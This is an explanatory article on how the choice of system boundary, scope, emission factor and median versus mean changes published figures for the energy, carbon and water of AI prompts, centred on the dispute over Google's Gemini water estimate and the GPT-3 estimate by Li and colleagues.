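# How the choice of what to count changes AI impact, incident, misuse and capability figures

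## What a system boundary is and how it changes a number

A system boundary is the rule that determines which activities, events or parts a metric counts. Every figure about artificial intelligence has one, whether or not the publisher states it, and two careful teams can arrive at very different figures for what looks like the same quantity. Water use is a well-known example. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had estimated that GPT-3, an older language model from OpenAI, consumes half a litre for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each.

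The larger number is nearly two hundred times the smaller. Part of the gap comes from what each team counted. Google's researchers counted the water that evaporates in cooling the company's data centres, while the academics also counted the water that evaporates at the power plants supplying the electricity. The teams also studied different models, in different years, with different information about electricity use, so the boundary doesn't explain the whole gap.

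### Direct, indirect and the unit of count

An effect is direct if it occurs at the thing being measured, and indirect if it occurs elsewhere because of it. For a data centre, water that evaporates from the cooling tower is direct, while water that evaporates at the power plant that supplies it is indirect. *ThirstyFLOPS* (Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues, 2025), a study of supercomputers, makes the same distinction and puts the water used to make the chips in a separate category, "embodied" water.

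Other writers use the same words differently. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, treat chip manufacturing as part of AI's "direct" footprint because they contrast that footprint with systemic effects, such as efficiency gains that lead people to use more of a resource. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) separates first-order impacts, which arise from an AI system as an object, from second-order impacts, which arise when people use the system to change something else, such as an industrial process. A power plant's water is indirect in the earlier sense but first-order in this one. The meaning of "direct footprint" therefore depends on what the author contrasts it with.

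The unit of count is one item in the metric, such as a prompt, an incident, a task or a trial participant. Units with the same name can differ between figures. A "prompt" in the Google figure is the median one on a live service, while Li and colleagues assumed a request of up to 800 words with a reply of 150 to 300 words.

The denominator is the quantity a count is divided by to give a rate. Suppose that training a model took 5 million litres of water. The same total works out to 5 millilitres per prompt if it is spread over a billion prompts, and 0.05 millilitres if it is spread over a hundred billion. Finally, the baseline is the situation a result is compared with, such as the same task done without AI. Some metrics have no baseline, while others depend almost entirely on which one is chosen.

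### Where the idea comes from

Engineers and accountants developed most of this vocabulary before anyone applied it to language models. The engineers' part comes from life-cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. ISO 14040, a 2006 standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out the method's principles, and the Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2023) reproduces its text. A companion standard, ISO 14044 (ISO, 2006), contains the detailed requirements.

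ISO 14040 breaks a product's life into "unit processes", the smallest steps for which an analyst has data on inputs and outputs. The system boundary is the set of criteria that determines which unit processes belong to the study. The standard calls the unit of count the "functional unit" and gives the example of drying hands. Comparing a paper towel with an electric dryer by weight makes no sense, so the analyst fixes a number of pairs of hands to dry, works out how much paper or hot air that takes, and traces each back through its own supply chain.

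The right unit depends on who needs the figure. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) gives two examples for machine learning. A company that develops large models might use a whole set of trained models as its unit, since that is what it pays to produce, while a customer might use one processed batch of queries. The paper argues that measurements without a standard unit or a consistent boundary are not comparable, even when the instruments are good.

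The accounting strand began in 1998, when an environmental group, the World Resources Institute, and a coalition of companies, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, set up the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The GHG Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard* sorts emissions by ownership instead of place. Direct emissions come from sources that the company owns or controls. Indirect emissions follow from its activities but arise at sources that belong to somebody else. The standard then divides these into three scopes:

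- **Scope 1** is the company's own sources, such as its boilers and vehicles.
- **Scope 2** is the generation of the electricity it buys and uses.
- **Scope 3** is everything else in the supply chain and in the use of its products.

Li and colleagues apply the scheme to water. Scope 1 covers cooling at the data centre, Scope 2 covers power plants and Scope 3 covers making the servers.

Scopes depend on ownership, so the same emissions can fall in different scopes for different firms. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a generator that emits 20 tonnes of greenhouse gas while producing 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. It sells the power to a trader, who sells it to a utility, which loses 5 megawatt-hours in its wires and delivers 95 to a final customer. The generator reports 20 tonnes in Scope 1. The utility reports 1 tonne in Scope 2, for the losses, and 19 in Scope 3. The customer reports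 19 tonnes in Scope 2 and may report the other 1 in Scope 3. The trader may list all 20 as optional information. The scheme is designed to prevent two firms from reporting the same tonne in the same scope, and none do here. But if all four firms disclose everything they can, their figures add up to 80 tonnes, although only 20 were emitted.

The same effect occurs when AI companies rent computers. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) point out in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* that emissions from training a model typically fall in a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 if it uses its own data centre, and in Scope 3 if it uses a cloud provider's machines. A developer that reports only the first two scopes could therefore lower its reported emissions by moving training to a cloud provider.

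### Shares and consequences

So far the boundary has enclosed things that exist, but it can also enclose things that would change. ISO 14040 describes both approaches in an annex without naming them. Most of the literature calls the first attributional and the second consequential. Attributional accounting assigns an activity its share of an existing impact, while consequential accounting estimates what would be different if the activity changed.

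The two can give different answers from the same data. In an invented example, an electricity grid supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours a day. Wind turbines generate 600 of them and evaporate no water. A steam plant generates the other 400 and evaporates 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 800,000 litres a day. A data centre on this grid uses 100 megawatt-hours a day.

The attributional method assigns the data centre a tenth of the water, 80,000 litres a day, because it uses a tenth of the electricity. If the data centre closed, the wind turbines would keep running because they have no fuel cost, and the grid operator would cut the steam plant's output by 100 megawatt-hours, saving 200,000 litres of water a day. This consequential figure is two and a half times the attributional one, though both are correct.

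The attributional number works for dividing up responsibility because all the customers' shares add up to the 800,000 litres that evaporated. If every customer on the grid instead claimed the consequential rate of 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the total would be 2 million litres, 2.5 times what the plant used. But a regulator who wanted to know how much water a closure would save would need the consequential number, because the attributional one would be misleading.

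The consequential figure also depends on what would have happened without the data centre, which nobody can observe. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute (2025), a training body for carbon accountants, notes that emission factors for consequential accounting have to cover both short-term changes in what power plants produce and long-term changes in what companies build. In the invented grid, suppose a developer built a sixth of the turbines only because the data centre had promised to buy their output. Without the data centre, demand and wind generation would each be 100 megawatt-hours lower. The steam plant would produce the same amount either way, so the consequential figure would drop from 200,000 litres to zero.

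In *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, Brander (2021) describes a real case in which Scottish whisky distillers reduced their reported emissions by burning leftover grain in place of fossil fuel. Livestock farmers who had fed that grain to their animals had to buy soy meal instead, which adds to soy cultivation and so to deforestation abroad. A reader objected that the grain might otherwise have rotted and released methane, which would reverse the result. Brander agreed that the method always measures change against a baseline, so a different baseline gives a different answer. Brander also said that full reporting of Scopes 1 to 3 would not solve the problem, because the distillery's supply chain does not include the farmer's new soy supplier.

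Gillenwater (2025), in *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting*, calls the first method "allocational", which makes it clearer that the method assigns responsibility. Most published AI footprints use this method or one close to it. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of a speech model called Moshi, is unusually explicit about its scope. It takes the attributional approach and covers research, development and training, so it excludes the model's later use.

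### Telling a boundary dispute from other disputes

Two figures for the same quantity can differ because they use different boundaries, because they use different input data, or because the quantity changed between measurements. These causes call for different remedies. Better meters can help settle a disagreement about how much electricity a prompt uses, but not one about whether power plants belong in the count.

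Converting both figures to the same boundary separates a boundary disagreement from other disagreements, because any difference that remains has another cause. Suppose a firm announces that a prompt to its model consumes 2 millilitres of water, counting only the data centre. A university team puts the figure at 12 millilitres, of which 3 evaporate at the data centre and 9 at the power plant. The firm also states that a prompt uses 1 watt-hour of electricity, and power plants on that grid evaporate 3 millilitres per watt-hour. This is enough information to convert either estimate to the other's boundary.

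| Boundary (invented figures, mL per prompt) | Firm | University team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Data centre only | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Data centre and power plant | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Nearly all of the disagreement disappears when the figures are compared on the narrow boundary, but most of it remains on the wide one. This is because the team's 9 millilitres at the power plant imply 3 watt-hours per prompt, three times the firm's figure, and the wide boundary shows that difference. How much of a dispute the boundary explains therefore depends on which boundary is used for the conversion, so anyone making the comparison should name the boundary or give results for both.

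Any difference that remains after converting the figures to the same boundary may have another cause. If the team estimated the electricity use and the firm metered it, the difference comes from the data. If the team studied last year's model and the firm has since replaced it with a more efficient one, both figures may be correct for the models they describe. Sometimes the figures can't be converted because a publisher has given a total without its parts.

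Energy researchers have done this on a large scale and call it harmonisation. Warner (2012) collected 99 estimates of the life-cycle emissions of nuclear power from light water reactors, which spanned a range of 220 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. After adjustment to consistent boundaries and consistent values for several technical parameters, the range was 110 grams, while the median fell only from 13 to 12. The adjustment changed boundaries and parameters together, so the halving cannot be attributed to boundaries alone, and Warner singles out the reactors' performance characteristics as especially important. *Life Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Utility-Scale Wind Power* did the same for 126 estimates for wind, which ran from 1.7 to 81 grams. NLR's *Life Cycle Assessment Harmonization*, a project of a US national laboratory, has extended the approach to about 3,000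 assessments of electricity generation and storage.

### Why no boundary is correct in itself

The right boundary depends on the question, so the widest one is not always best. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed framework for companies, leans toward a wide boundary. It warns that counting only the energy of active AI chips understates the footprint, as does counting only the main model's reply when safety filters and other supporting software also run. Both warnings are sound if the question is how large the total burden is. But a town deciding whether its river can supply a new cooling tower does not need to count water that evaporates at a power plant in another river basin.

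The older standards also tie the boundary to purpose. In ISO 14040, the choice of what to model depends on the study's goal, its audience, the available data and the cost of getting more, and the standard states that there is no single method. The GHG Protocol bases the boundary on the purpose of the information and the needs of its users.

ISO 14040 and the GHG Protocol differ on small items. ISO 14040 lets analysts skip flows that would not significantly change a study's conclusions. The GHG Protocol cautions against minimum thresholds because leaving out every source below a certain size builds in an underestimate, and because a company has to quantify a source before it can know that it is small enough to ignore. The objection is fair, though a rough estimate is often enough to show that a source is negligible.

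People can use evidence to argue about whether a boundary fits a question, so the choice is not a matter of taste. The whisky distillers' inventory was a proper way to measure what their own sites emitted, but a bad way to judge whether the switch helped the climate.

The choice of system boundary affects four kinds of figures about AI. Environmental figures give the energy, carbon or water for one prompt, and the totals depend on whether power plants, idle machines and chip factories are counted. Incident tallies count events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and they depend on what qualifies as an incident and when several reports are treated as one incident. Misuse uplift is how much access to an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful, and estimates of it depend on what people without that access are allowed to use instead. Capability benchmarks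 score AI on a set of tasks, and the score depends on whether the test covers a bare model or a model with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

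## How the energy, carbon and water of one prompt are calculated

Most published figures for a prompt's carbon emissions or water use start with the electricity it uses, in watt-hours (Wh). Analysts multiply this by the carbon emitted per unit of electricity to estimate emissions, and by the water evaporated per unit to estimate water use. Any error in the energy figure therefore carries over into the other two. Google and the academics who studied GPT-3 both used this method, but Google metered its own machines, while the academics had to assume an energy figure.

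### Google's energy figure

Elsworth and colleagues began by listing every model that takes part in answering a Gemini prompt, including the supporting models that classify prompts, rank answers or decide which model should reply. They found the machines running those models, read the power that each one drew, and multiplied it by the hours the machine spent assigned to the job. Dividing the total by the number of prompts over the same period, at least a day, gave the energy per prompt. These are the results for May 2025:

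| Component | Whole fleet (Wh) | Most efficient tenth of data centres (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, and the host is the ordinary computer that runs them. Idle machines are spare capacity for a surge in traffic or a failure elsewhere. Overhead is mostly cooling and power conversion. Engineers measure it with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole facility uses divided by the electricity its computers use. Google's average PUE is 1.09, so each watt-hour the computers use adds 0.09 watt-hours of overhead.

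The paper compares its 0.24 Wh with a figure of 0.10 Wh, which is meant to resemble what earlier studies measured. The lower figure counts only the accelerators, and only in the tenth of data centres that use the least energy per prompt. The paper uses those data centres because laboratory benchmarks usually keep their chips busy and so look more efficient than a live service. The table shows two causes for the 2.4-fold gap. Counting all four components instead of only the accelerators multiplies the figure by about 1.7, and including the whole fleet instead of only the most efficient data centres multiplies it by about 1.4.

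Google's boundary, though wide, covers only energy that the company controls, so it excludes the networks that carry a prompt to Google and the phone or laptop that sends it. The paper also omits the network inside the data centre, whose energy use it estimates to be negligible for a text prompt. Google does control training, but the paper leaves it for future work.

### Which prompt is the median one

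To find the energy used by its "median prompt", Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted prompts along the ranking until it had covered half of all text prompts. The published figure is the average for the model it had reached. Google did not rank individual prompts, although the phrase suggests that it did.

In an invented example, a small model answers 60 of every 100 prompts at an average of 0.2 Wh each, a medium model answers 30 at 0.5 Wh, and a large model answers 10 at 5 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh because the small model answers more than half of the prompts. The mean is 0.77 Wh, nearly four times as high, because the large model uses about two-thirds of the electricity.

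Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few models with long outputs or little traffic distort the mean, and those outliers change a lot over time. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe a typical user's prompt. But multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts doesn't give Google's total, and the paper doesn't report the mean.

The method also affects comparisons over time. In the example, if the small model handled 45 prompts instead of 60, the median would jump from 0.2 to 0.5 Wh even though no model had changed. The paper reports that the energy of the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Part of the factor of 23 could come from moving the median prompt to a smaller model, which would save energy on that prompt but not necessarily across the whole service.

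### From energy to carbon

Turning watt-hours into carbon requires an emission factor, the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (gCO2e) emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. The GHG Protocol recognises two kinds. A location-based factor is the average for the grid that supplies the data centre. A market-based factor depends on the company's electricity contracts. If the company buys a wind farm's output and the accompanying certificates, it can count that electricity as carbon-free even if the data centre's grid burns gas.

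Google's location-based factor for 2024 was 345 gCO2e per kWh. Its clean-energy purchases took off 251, leaving a market-based factor of 94. The two calculations for a 0.24 Wh prompt are:

- **Market-based:** 0.00024 kWh × 94 = 0.023 g. Adding 0.010 g, nearly all for making the hardware, gives 0.033 g.
- **Location-based:** 0.00024 kWh × 345 = 0.083 g. Adding the same 0.010 g gives 0.093 g.

Elsworth and colleagues published the market-based result, rounded to 0.03 g. The location-based result is nearly three times as high for the same prompt on the same machines. The choice also changes the share of the total that comes from manufacturing the hardware, which is about 30% of the market-based result and 11% of the location-based one.

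The choice between market-based and location-based emission factors also changes the trend. The paper reports a 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt over the year, partly because Google's market-based factor dropped from 135 to 94. The location-based factor dropped only from 366 to 345. Using the location-based factor for both years gives about a 35-fold fall, nearly all from lower energy use.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites an even wider gap in the documentation for Meta's Llama 3.3 model, which lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes on a location basis and zero on a market basis.

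Supporters of market-based figures argue that they reward companies for buying clean power, while a grid average hides those purchases. Critics can reply that a contract doesn't change which power plants serve the data centre. The framework recommends publishing both figures. It also identifies a loophole in the market-based method, which is that a provider could assign all its clean-energy contracts to one product and bring that product's market-based emissions close to zero without buying any more clean power. Under the framework, providers should therefore disclose how they divide the contracts among their services.

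### Google's water figure

Elsworth and colleagues calculated water use by multiplying the computers' energy, about 0.22 Wh excluding overhead, by 1.15 litres per kWh. These rounded inputs give 0.25 mL, and the paper's unrounded ones give 0.26 mL. The 1.15 figure is an average for the data centres that run Google's language models. It measures consumption, which is the water a site takes in minus the water it returns. Google consumes about 80% of the water it withdraws, so the same prompt requires withdrawing roughly 0.33 mL.

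The paper's carbon figure of 0.03 g consists mainly of emissions from generating electricity, while its water figure of 0.26 mL counts only water used at the data centre and excludes water used by power plants. Both choices are common in the industry, but a reader who sees the two figures side by side could easily assume that they cover the same activities.

### Adding the water at the power plant

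Li and colleagues include generation. Their formula for the water that a request consumes has two parts:

*water = (server energy × on-site rate) + (server energy × PUE × power-plant rate)*

The first part is the same calculation as Google's. The second part includes PUE because a power plant has to supply the cooling equipment as well as the servers. A data centre can therefore reduce its own water use while increasing the power plant's. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, evaporate no water on site, but they usually need more electricity than cooling towers.

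For GPT-3 in an average Microsoft data centre in the United States, the paper assumes that a request uses 4 Wh at the server. The data centre uses 0.55 litres of water on site per kWh of server energy, which gives 2.2 mL. Power plants use 3.142 litres per kWh generated, and the data centre draws 1.17 times the server energy (its PUE), which gives another 14.7 mL. The total is 16.9 mL, 87% of it used at power plants.

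The paper repeats the calculation for 17 individual locations. Energy per request is always 4 Wh, so the differences come from cooling and local electricity supply:

| Location | On site (mL) | Power plant (mL) | Total (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| US average | 2.2 | 14.7 | 16.9 |
| Indonesia | 7.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 |
| India | 0.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Arizona | 6.5 | 23.4 | 29.9 |
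| Washington State | 3.8 | 43.7 | 47.5 |

India and Indonesia have almost the same total, but counting only the water used at the data centre would give zero for India and 7.6 mL for Indonesia. Microsoft was still building both sites in 2023, so their cooling figures are projections. Washington's total is high because most of the state's electricity comes from hydroelectric dams, and the method counts the extra evaporation from reservoirs as water consumed by power generation. Washington sets the low end of the paper's headline range of 10 to 50 responses per half-litre bottle, while Ireland, at about 70, falls outside that range.

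These totals depend on inputs that the researchers couldn't measure. The 4 Wh comes from OpenAI's statement that GPT-3 uses on the order of 0.4 kWh to generate 100 pages of text, or 4 Wh per page. Li and colleagues suspected that this covered only the graphics chips while they generate text, but assumed it for the whole server. They consider it conservative because Falcon-180B, a model of similar size, used about 16 Wh per request in tests. Using 16 Wh would quadruple every figure in the table. The power-plant rate is also uncertain. A recent US government-backed report on data centres gives 4.35 litres per kWh instead of 3.142, which would raise the US average from 16.9 to about 22.6 mL.

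Like a location-based carbon figure, the figure for water used at power plants depends on the local grid and doesn't account for the company's energy contracts. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a note that firms with renewable-energy agreements may have lower market-based water footprints. The full method also counts the water used to make servers, spread over their working life, but the GPT-3 estimate leaves it out because manufacturers publish too little data.

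OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020. The researchers chose it because Microsoft, which hosted it, had published cooling data for each location. The formula works for any model, but the 16.9 mL figure is not an estimate for any chatbot in use today.

### What other companies have published

Mistral AI, a French developer, went further than Google by commissioning a life-cycle assessment. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that a 400-token reply from the company's assistant, Le Chat, causes 1.14 gCO2e of emissions and consumes 45 mL of water. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME worked on the study, and two other consultancies reviewed it.

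Mistral counts the manufacture of servers, uses location-based emissions for electricity and excludes users' devices. Its carbon figure is about 35 times Google's published 0.033 g but only about 12 times the location-based 0.093 g, so the treatment of clean-energy contracts accounts for roughly a factor of three. Mistral's announcement doesn't give the energy per reply or split the 45 mL of water between data centres, power plants and factories, so the water figure can't be converted to Google's boundary.

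OpenAI has published less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh and about 0.3 mL of water. Elsworth and colleagues point out that he didn't explain what the numbers include. The water figure probably excludes power plants, because it works out at a little under 1 litre per kWh, which is close to Google's on-site rate and far below the roughly 3 litres per kWh that US power generation evaporates.

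Companies have published few newer figures. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) found that no major provider publishes the energy its models use per token, and used the 2025 disclosures from Google and Mistral as reference points. Google's sustainability website already lists the company's 2026 environmental report but still cites the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. Estimates for newer models therefore come mostly from outsiders.

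### Adding training

Including training in a per-prompt figure means dividing a fixed total across everything the model will ever produce. Mistral reports 20.4 kilotonnes of CO2e and 281,000 cubic metres of water for its Large 2 model. It labels these totals the footprint of training but adds that they apply "after 18 months of usage", and The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* treats them as covering both training and operation.

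If the total is for training alone, spreading it over 18 billion replies adds about 1.14 g to each, which doubles the published figure. Mistral hasn't said how many replies the model has produced.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes a default figure for training emissions that companies buying AI services can use. It assumes that training a leading model emits 10,000 tonnes and that the model handles 100 trillion tokens over its life, which comes to 0.1 kg per million tokens. The paper also assumes that Google's median prompt is about 500 tokens long, so the default would add 0.05 g per prompt, more than the 0.033 g Google reported for everything it counted. In the paper's example of a small financial firm, training accounts for 32% to 56% of emissions. Because the result depends heavily on an undisclosed number of tokens, the paper recommends listing training separately.

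What counts as training is also disputed. Developers run many experiments and train many models they never release. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reports that final training runs used less than a quarter of research computing at the three companies studied. The guide estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of development energy. That is 2.5 times Google's figure, although the two figures cover different prompts and services.

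Llopis-Garcia estimated the effect of this choice directly. For a mid-range model on an average grid, the emissions from electricity, hardware, data-centre construction and final training runs come to 0.039 kg per million tokens billed. Counting all model development instead of just the final runs makes the figure 1.5 to 2.9 times as high. The 0.039 kg total is less than half of the 0.1 kg that the other framework assigns to training alone, so the two methods, published in the same year, differ in the size of training emissions as well as in where they count them.

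Estimates of the emissions from manufacturing hardware agree more closely. The framework's default comes to about 0.009 g for a 500-token prompt, and Google calculated 0.010 g for its own equipment.

### When one prompt starts many model calls

All the figures so far describe one question and one answer. An AI agent instead plans a task, runs commands, reads the results and tries again, and each step is another call to the model. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, one prompt from the user can set off from 5 to more than 50 calls.

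The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of his own logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). He typed 1,138 prompts, which triggered more than 14,000 model calls and used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that this took 170 kWh of electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The central estimate is roughly 600 times Google's median for a chat prompt. At Google's rate of water use for on-site cooling, 150 Wh would require about 160 mL of water, compared with 0.26 mL for the chat prompt.

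The logs record the exact number of tokens, but the energy per token is an estimate. The main calculation uses the framework's factors, which its developers derived from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt and their own assumed length of 500 tokens. It therefore applies an energy rate based on Gemini chats to another company's models. Two other published sets of factors gave totals within the same wide range, 70 to 330 kWh. Much of that uncertainty comes from the energy needed to re-read earlier text, which the model did at each step and which made up about 96% of the tokens. Hausfather assumed that re-reading a token takes 10% of the energy of processing a new one, with limits of 1% and 25%.

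Hausfather is also a heavy user. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh for about 10 million tokens, while *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimated that a median Claude Code session used 41 Wh for 592,000 tokens. These figures work out to 60 and 69 Wh per million tokens, so nearly all of the 15-fold difference in energy comes from the number of tokens per session.

The Sustainable AI Group, which estimates the footprint of commercial models by testing open ones under realistic conditions, reported a much smaller multiple in September 2026. On the same model, its typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agentic session used more than 100 times as much. These ratios don't contradict Hausfather's 600, because they compare whole sessions, while his compares the energy used by one typed agent instruction with that used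 by one chat prompt.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* and Llopis-Garcia both avoid the problem by measuring per million tokens instead of per prompt. This works better for agents, but the electricity used per token also varies. The framework estimates that producing a token takes three times as much electricity as reading a new one, so a single average rate will be wrong for any user with an unusual mix of reading, re-reading and writing.

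## Why estimates of water per prompt disagree

In August 2025, on the day Google released its Gemini study, two researchers whose work the study cites told The Verge, a technology news site, that its water figure was misleading. The dispute was partly about which water to count and partly about how much electricity a prompt uses. The published numbers are detailed enough to separate the two.

### The exchange between Google and its critics

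Elsworth and colleagues described their figure of 0.26 mL per prompt as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates", which they put at 45 to 50 mL. The 45 mL figure is Mistral's life-cycle estimate for a reply from Le Chat. The 50 mL figure is the top of Li and colleagues' range for GPT-3 and includes water evaporated at power plants.

Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and one of Li's co-authors, accused Google of "hiding the critical information". Alex de Vries-Gao, who founded the website Digiconomist and studies the energy demand of data centres, said that readers saw only "the tip of the iceberg". Calma reported in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops* that their main objection was that Google left out indirect water and then compared the result with a total that included it. They also objected that Google compared a median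 with averages, and Ren criticised it for not giving the length of its median prompt. A further complaint, that Google published only market-based carbon emissions, does not affect the water figure.

Google told The Verge that it was open to submitting the paper for peer review but declined to answer the site's other questions on the record. It later sent a statement to the Belgian technology site ITdaily, whose article *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* quotes the company as calling the Riverside research "flawed" and saying that it wanted a repeatable method for comparing AI's "operational footprint". Google also said that general assumptions suit high-level estimates but obscure precise benchmarking. That is a fair criticism of the 4 Wh that Li and colleagues assumed for a GPT-3 request, but it doesn't answer the objection about power plants.

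Counting the indirect water used by power plants brings Gemini's figure to about 1 mL. The same article reports Ren as saying that the figure would rise to 50 mL, but this is a misreading, because the 50 mL applies to GPT-3 in the locations where electricity takes the most water.

### How much of the gap the boundary explains

Google's 0.26 mL is an average across its data centres, so the closest equivalent is the 16.9 mL that Li and colleagues calculated for an average Microsoft data centre in the United States, which is 65 times as much. The 50 mL figure is a poor basis for comparison because it is an extreme.

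Both figures can be calculated with or without the water used to generate electricity. Google's prompt uses 0.24 Wh, including data-centre overhead. At 3.14 litres per kWh, the US average that Li and colleagues used, power plants evaporate about 0.75 mL to generate that electricity. Adding the water used at the data centre brings the total to about 1.0 mL.

| Water per prompt (mL) | Gemini, median prompt | GPT-3, US average | Ratio |
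|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre only | 0.26 | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| Power plant only | 0.75 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 16.9 | 16.7 |

The 16.9 mL estimate for GPT-3 is 65 times Google's 0.26 mL estimate for Gemini, partly because it includes water used by power plants as well as by the data centre. How much of the gap comes from including power plants depends on the order of the calculation. Adding power plants to Google's figure multiplies it by 3.9, and switching from Gemini to GPT-3 then multiplies it by 16.7. Switching to GPT-3 first, while still counting only the data centre, multiplies Google's figure by 8.5, and adding power plants then multiplies it by 7.7.

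The order matters because the two companies cool their data centres differently. For each kWh that its servers use, Google evaporates 1.15 litres of water on site, and the power plants evaporate about 3.4. For Microsoft's US data centres, the figures are 0.55 litres on site and about 3.7 at the power plants. Including power-plant water therefore multiplies Google's on-site figure by about 4 and Microsoft's by nearly 8. The energy per prompt doesn't affect these multipliers, because both kinds of water use are proportional to it.

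The order of the adjustments matters much more in millilitres than on a logarithmic scale. The two published figures are 16.6 mL apart. Adding power-plant water to Google's figure closes less than 5% of that gap, while removing it from the GPT-3 figure closes 88%. A critic of Google could therefore attribute 88% of the difference to the boundary and a defender 5%, both with correct arithmetic. A logarithmic scale is fairer for quantities that multiply. On that scale, the boundary explains about a third of the gap when power-plant water is added to Google's figure and half when it is removed from the GPT-3 figure.

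Most of the remaining difference comes from energy use. Li and colleagues assumed 4 Wh per prompt at the server, about 18 times what Google measured. Their estimate of on-site water use is only 8.5 times Google's because Google's figure includes about twice as much on-site evaporation per kWh.

Elsworth and colleagues offer three reasons why their figures are much lower than earlier ones. They measured a live service instead of estimating, earlier studies used open models that were probably less efficient, and large services process many prompts at once. All three are plausible explanations for the energy gap, and GPT-3's age is another. Elsworth and colleagues don't mention water used at power plants as a reason for the difference.

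The objection about medians and averages also concerns the energy part of the gap. Nobody outside Google can calculate how much it matters without the company's mean. The GPT-3 figure describes a single assumed request, not an average over users, and the "average" in the table refers to the data centres. Ren and de Vries-Gao were therefore right that the two figures describe different kinds of prompt, but replacing Google's median with a mean would not have made them match.

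Google's median Gemini prompt uses far less water than the GPT-3 estimate, but the gap is "orders of magnitude" only if the GPT-3 figure includes water used at power plants and Google's doesn't. If both include only the data centre, Google's figure is 8.5 times lower than the US average for GPT-3, a little less than one order of magnitude. If both also include power plants, it is 16.7 times lower, a little more than one. The largest gap also depends on using the top of the GPT-3 range.

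### What the power-plant figure assumes

The 1.0 mL total applies an American rate to data centres around the world. Elsworth and colleagues don't say where Gemini's prompts run, so a better rate isn't available. In the table Li and colleagues compiled, power plants evaporate 1.29 litres per kWh in Texas and 9.50 in Washington State. At those rates, a Gemini prompt would use a total of 0.57 or 2.5 mL. Counting power plants' water would therefore multiply Google's figure by between about 2 and 10.

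The figure for a worldwide fleet of data centres should fall well inside that range. Li and colleagues calculated from Meta's report that electricity for its data centres worldwide took 3.7 litres of water per kWh in 2023. At that rate, a Gemini prompt would use 1.15 mL in total. PC Gamer's *'They're just hiding the critical information'* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that 60% of data centres' water consumption is indirect. If that share held for Google, the total would be 0.65 mL per prompt.

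Using the higher US rate of 4.35 litres per kWh instead of 3.14 raises the Gemini total to 1.3 mL, five times the on-site figure. It also raises the GPT-3 total to about 22.6 mL, so the gap between the two on the wide boundary only grows from 16.7-fold to 17.3-fold. Changing the rate for Gemini alone would reduce the gap to 13-fold and understate the energy difference.

Much of the uncertainty in these rates comes from hydropower. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and analysts have to decide how much of it to attribute to electricity. In *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 studies, Masanet (2026) describes two decisions behind the published rates: whether to subtract the water that would have evaporated from the land and river without the dam, and how to divide the evaporation among a reservoir's uses, which may include irrigation, flood control and recreation. In one US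 source, attributing all the evaporation to electricity without subtracting anything gives 84 litres per kWh. Subtracting the evaporation expected without the dam and splitting the rest equally among the uses gives 4.32. Masanet calls these conventions arbitrary, and estimates that differences in study design like those in published studies could change a figure for US data centres about 24-fold.

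Andy Masley, a critic of the popular water figures, would leave out reservoir evaporation because, he argues in *I might have found the specific way*, the same water would evaporate whether or not a data centre bought the electricity. He puts reservoirs at about half of the US grid's water consumption. Leaving them out would reduce GPT-3's figure for Washington State from 47.5 mL to about 5.5 mL, and Gemini's total at the US rate from 1.0 mL to roughly 0.6 mL.

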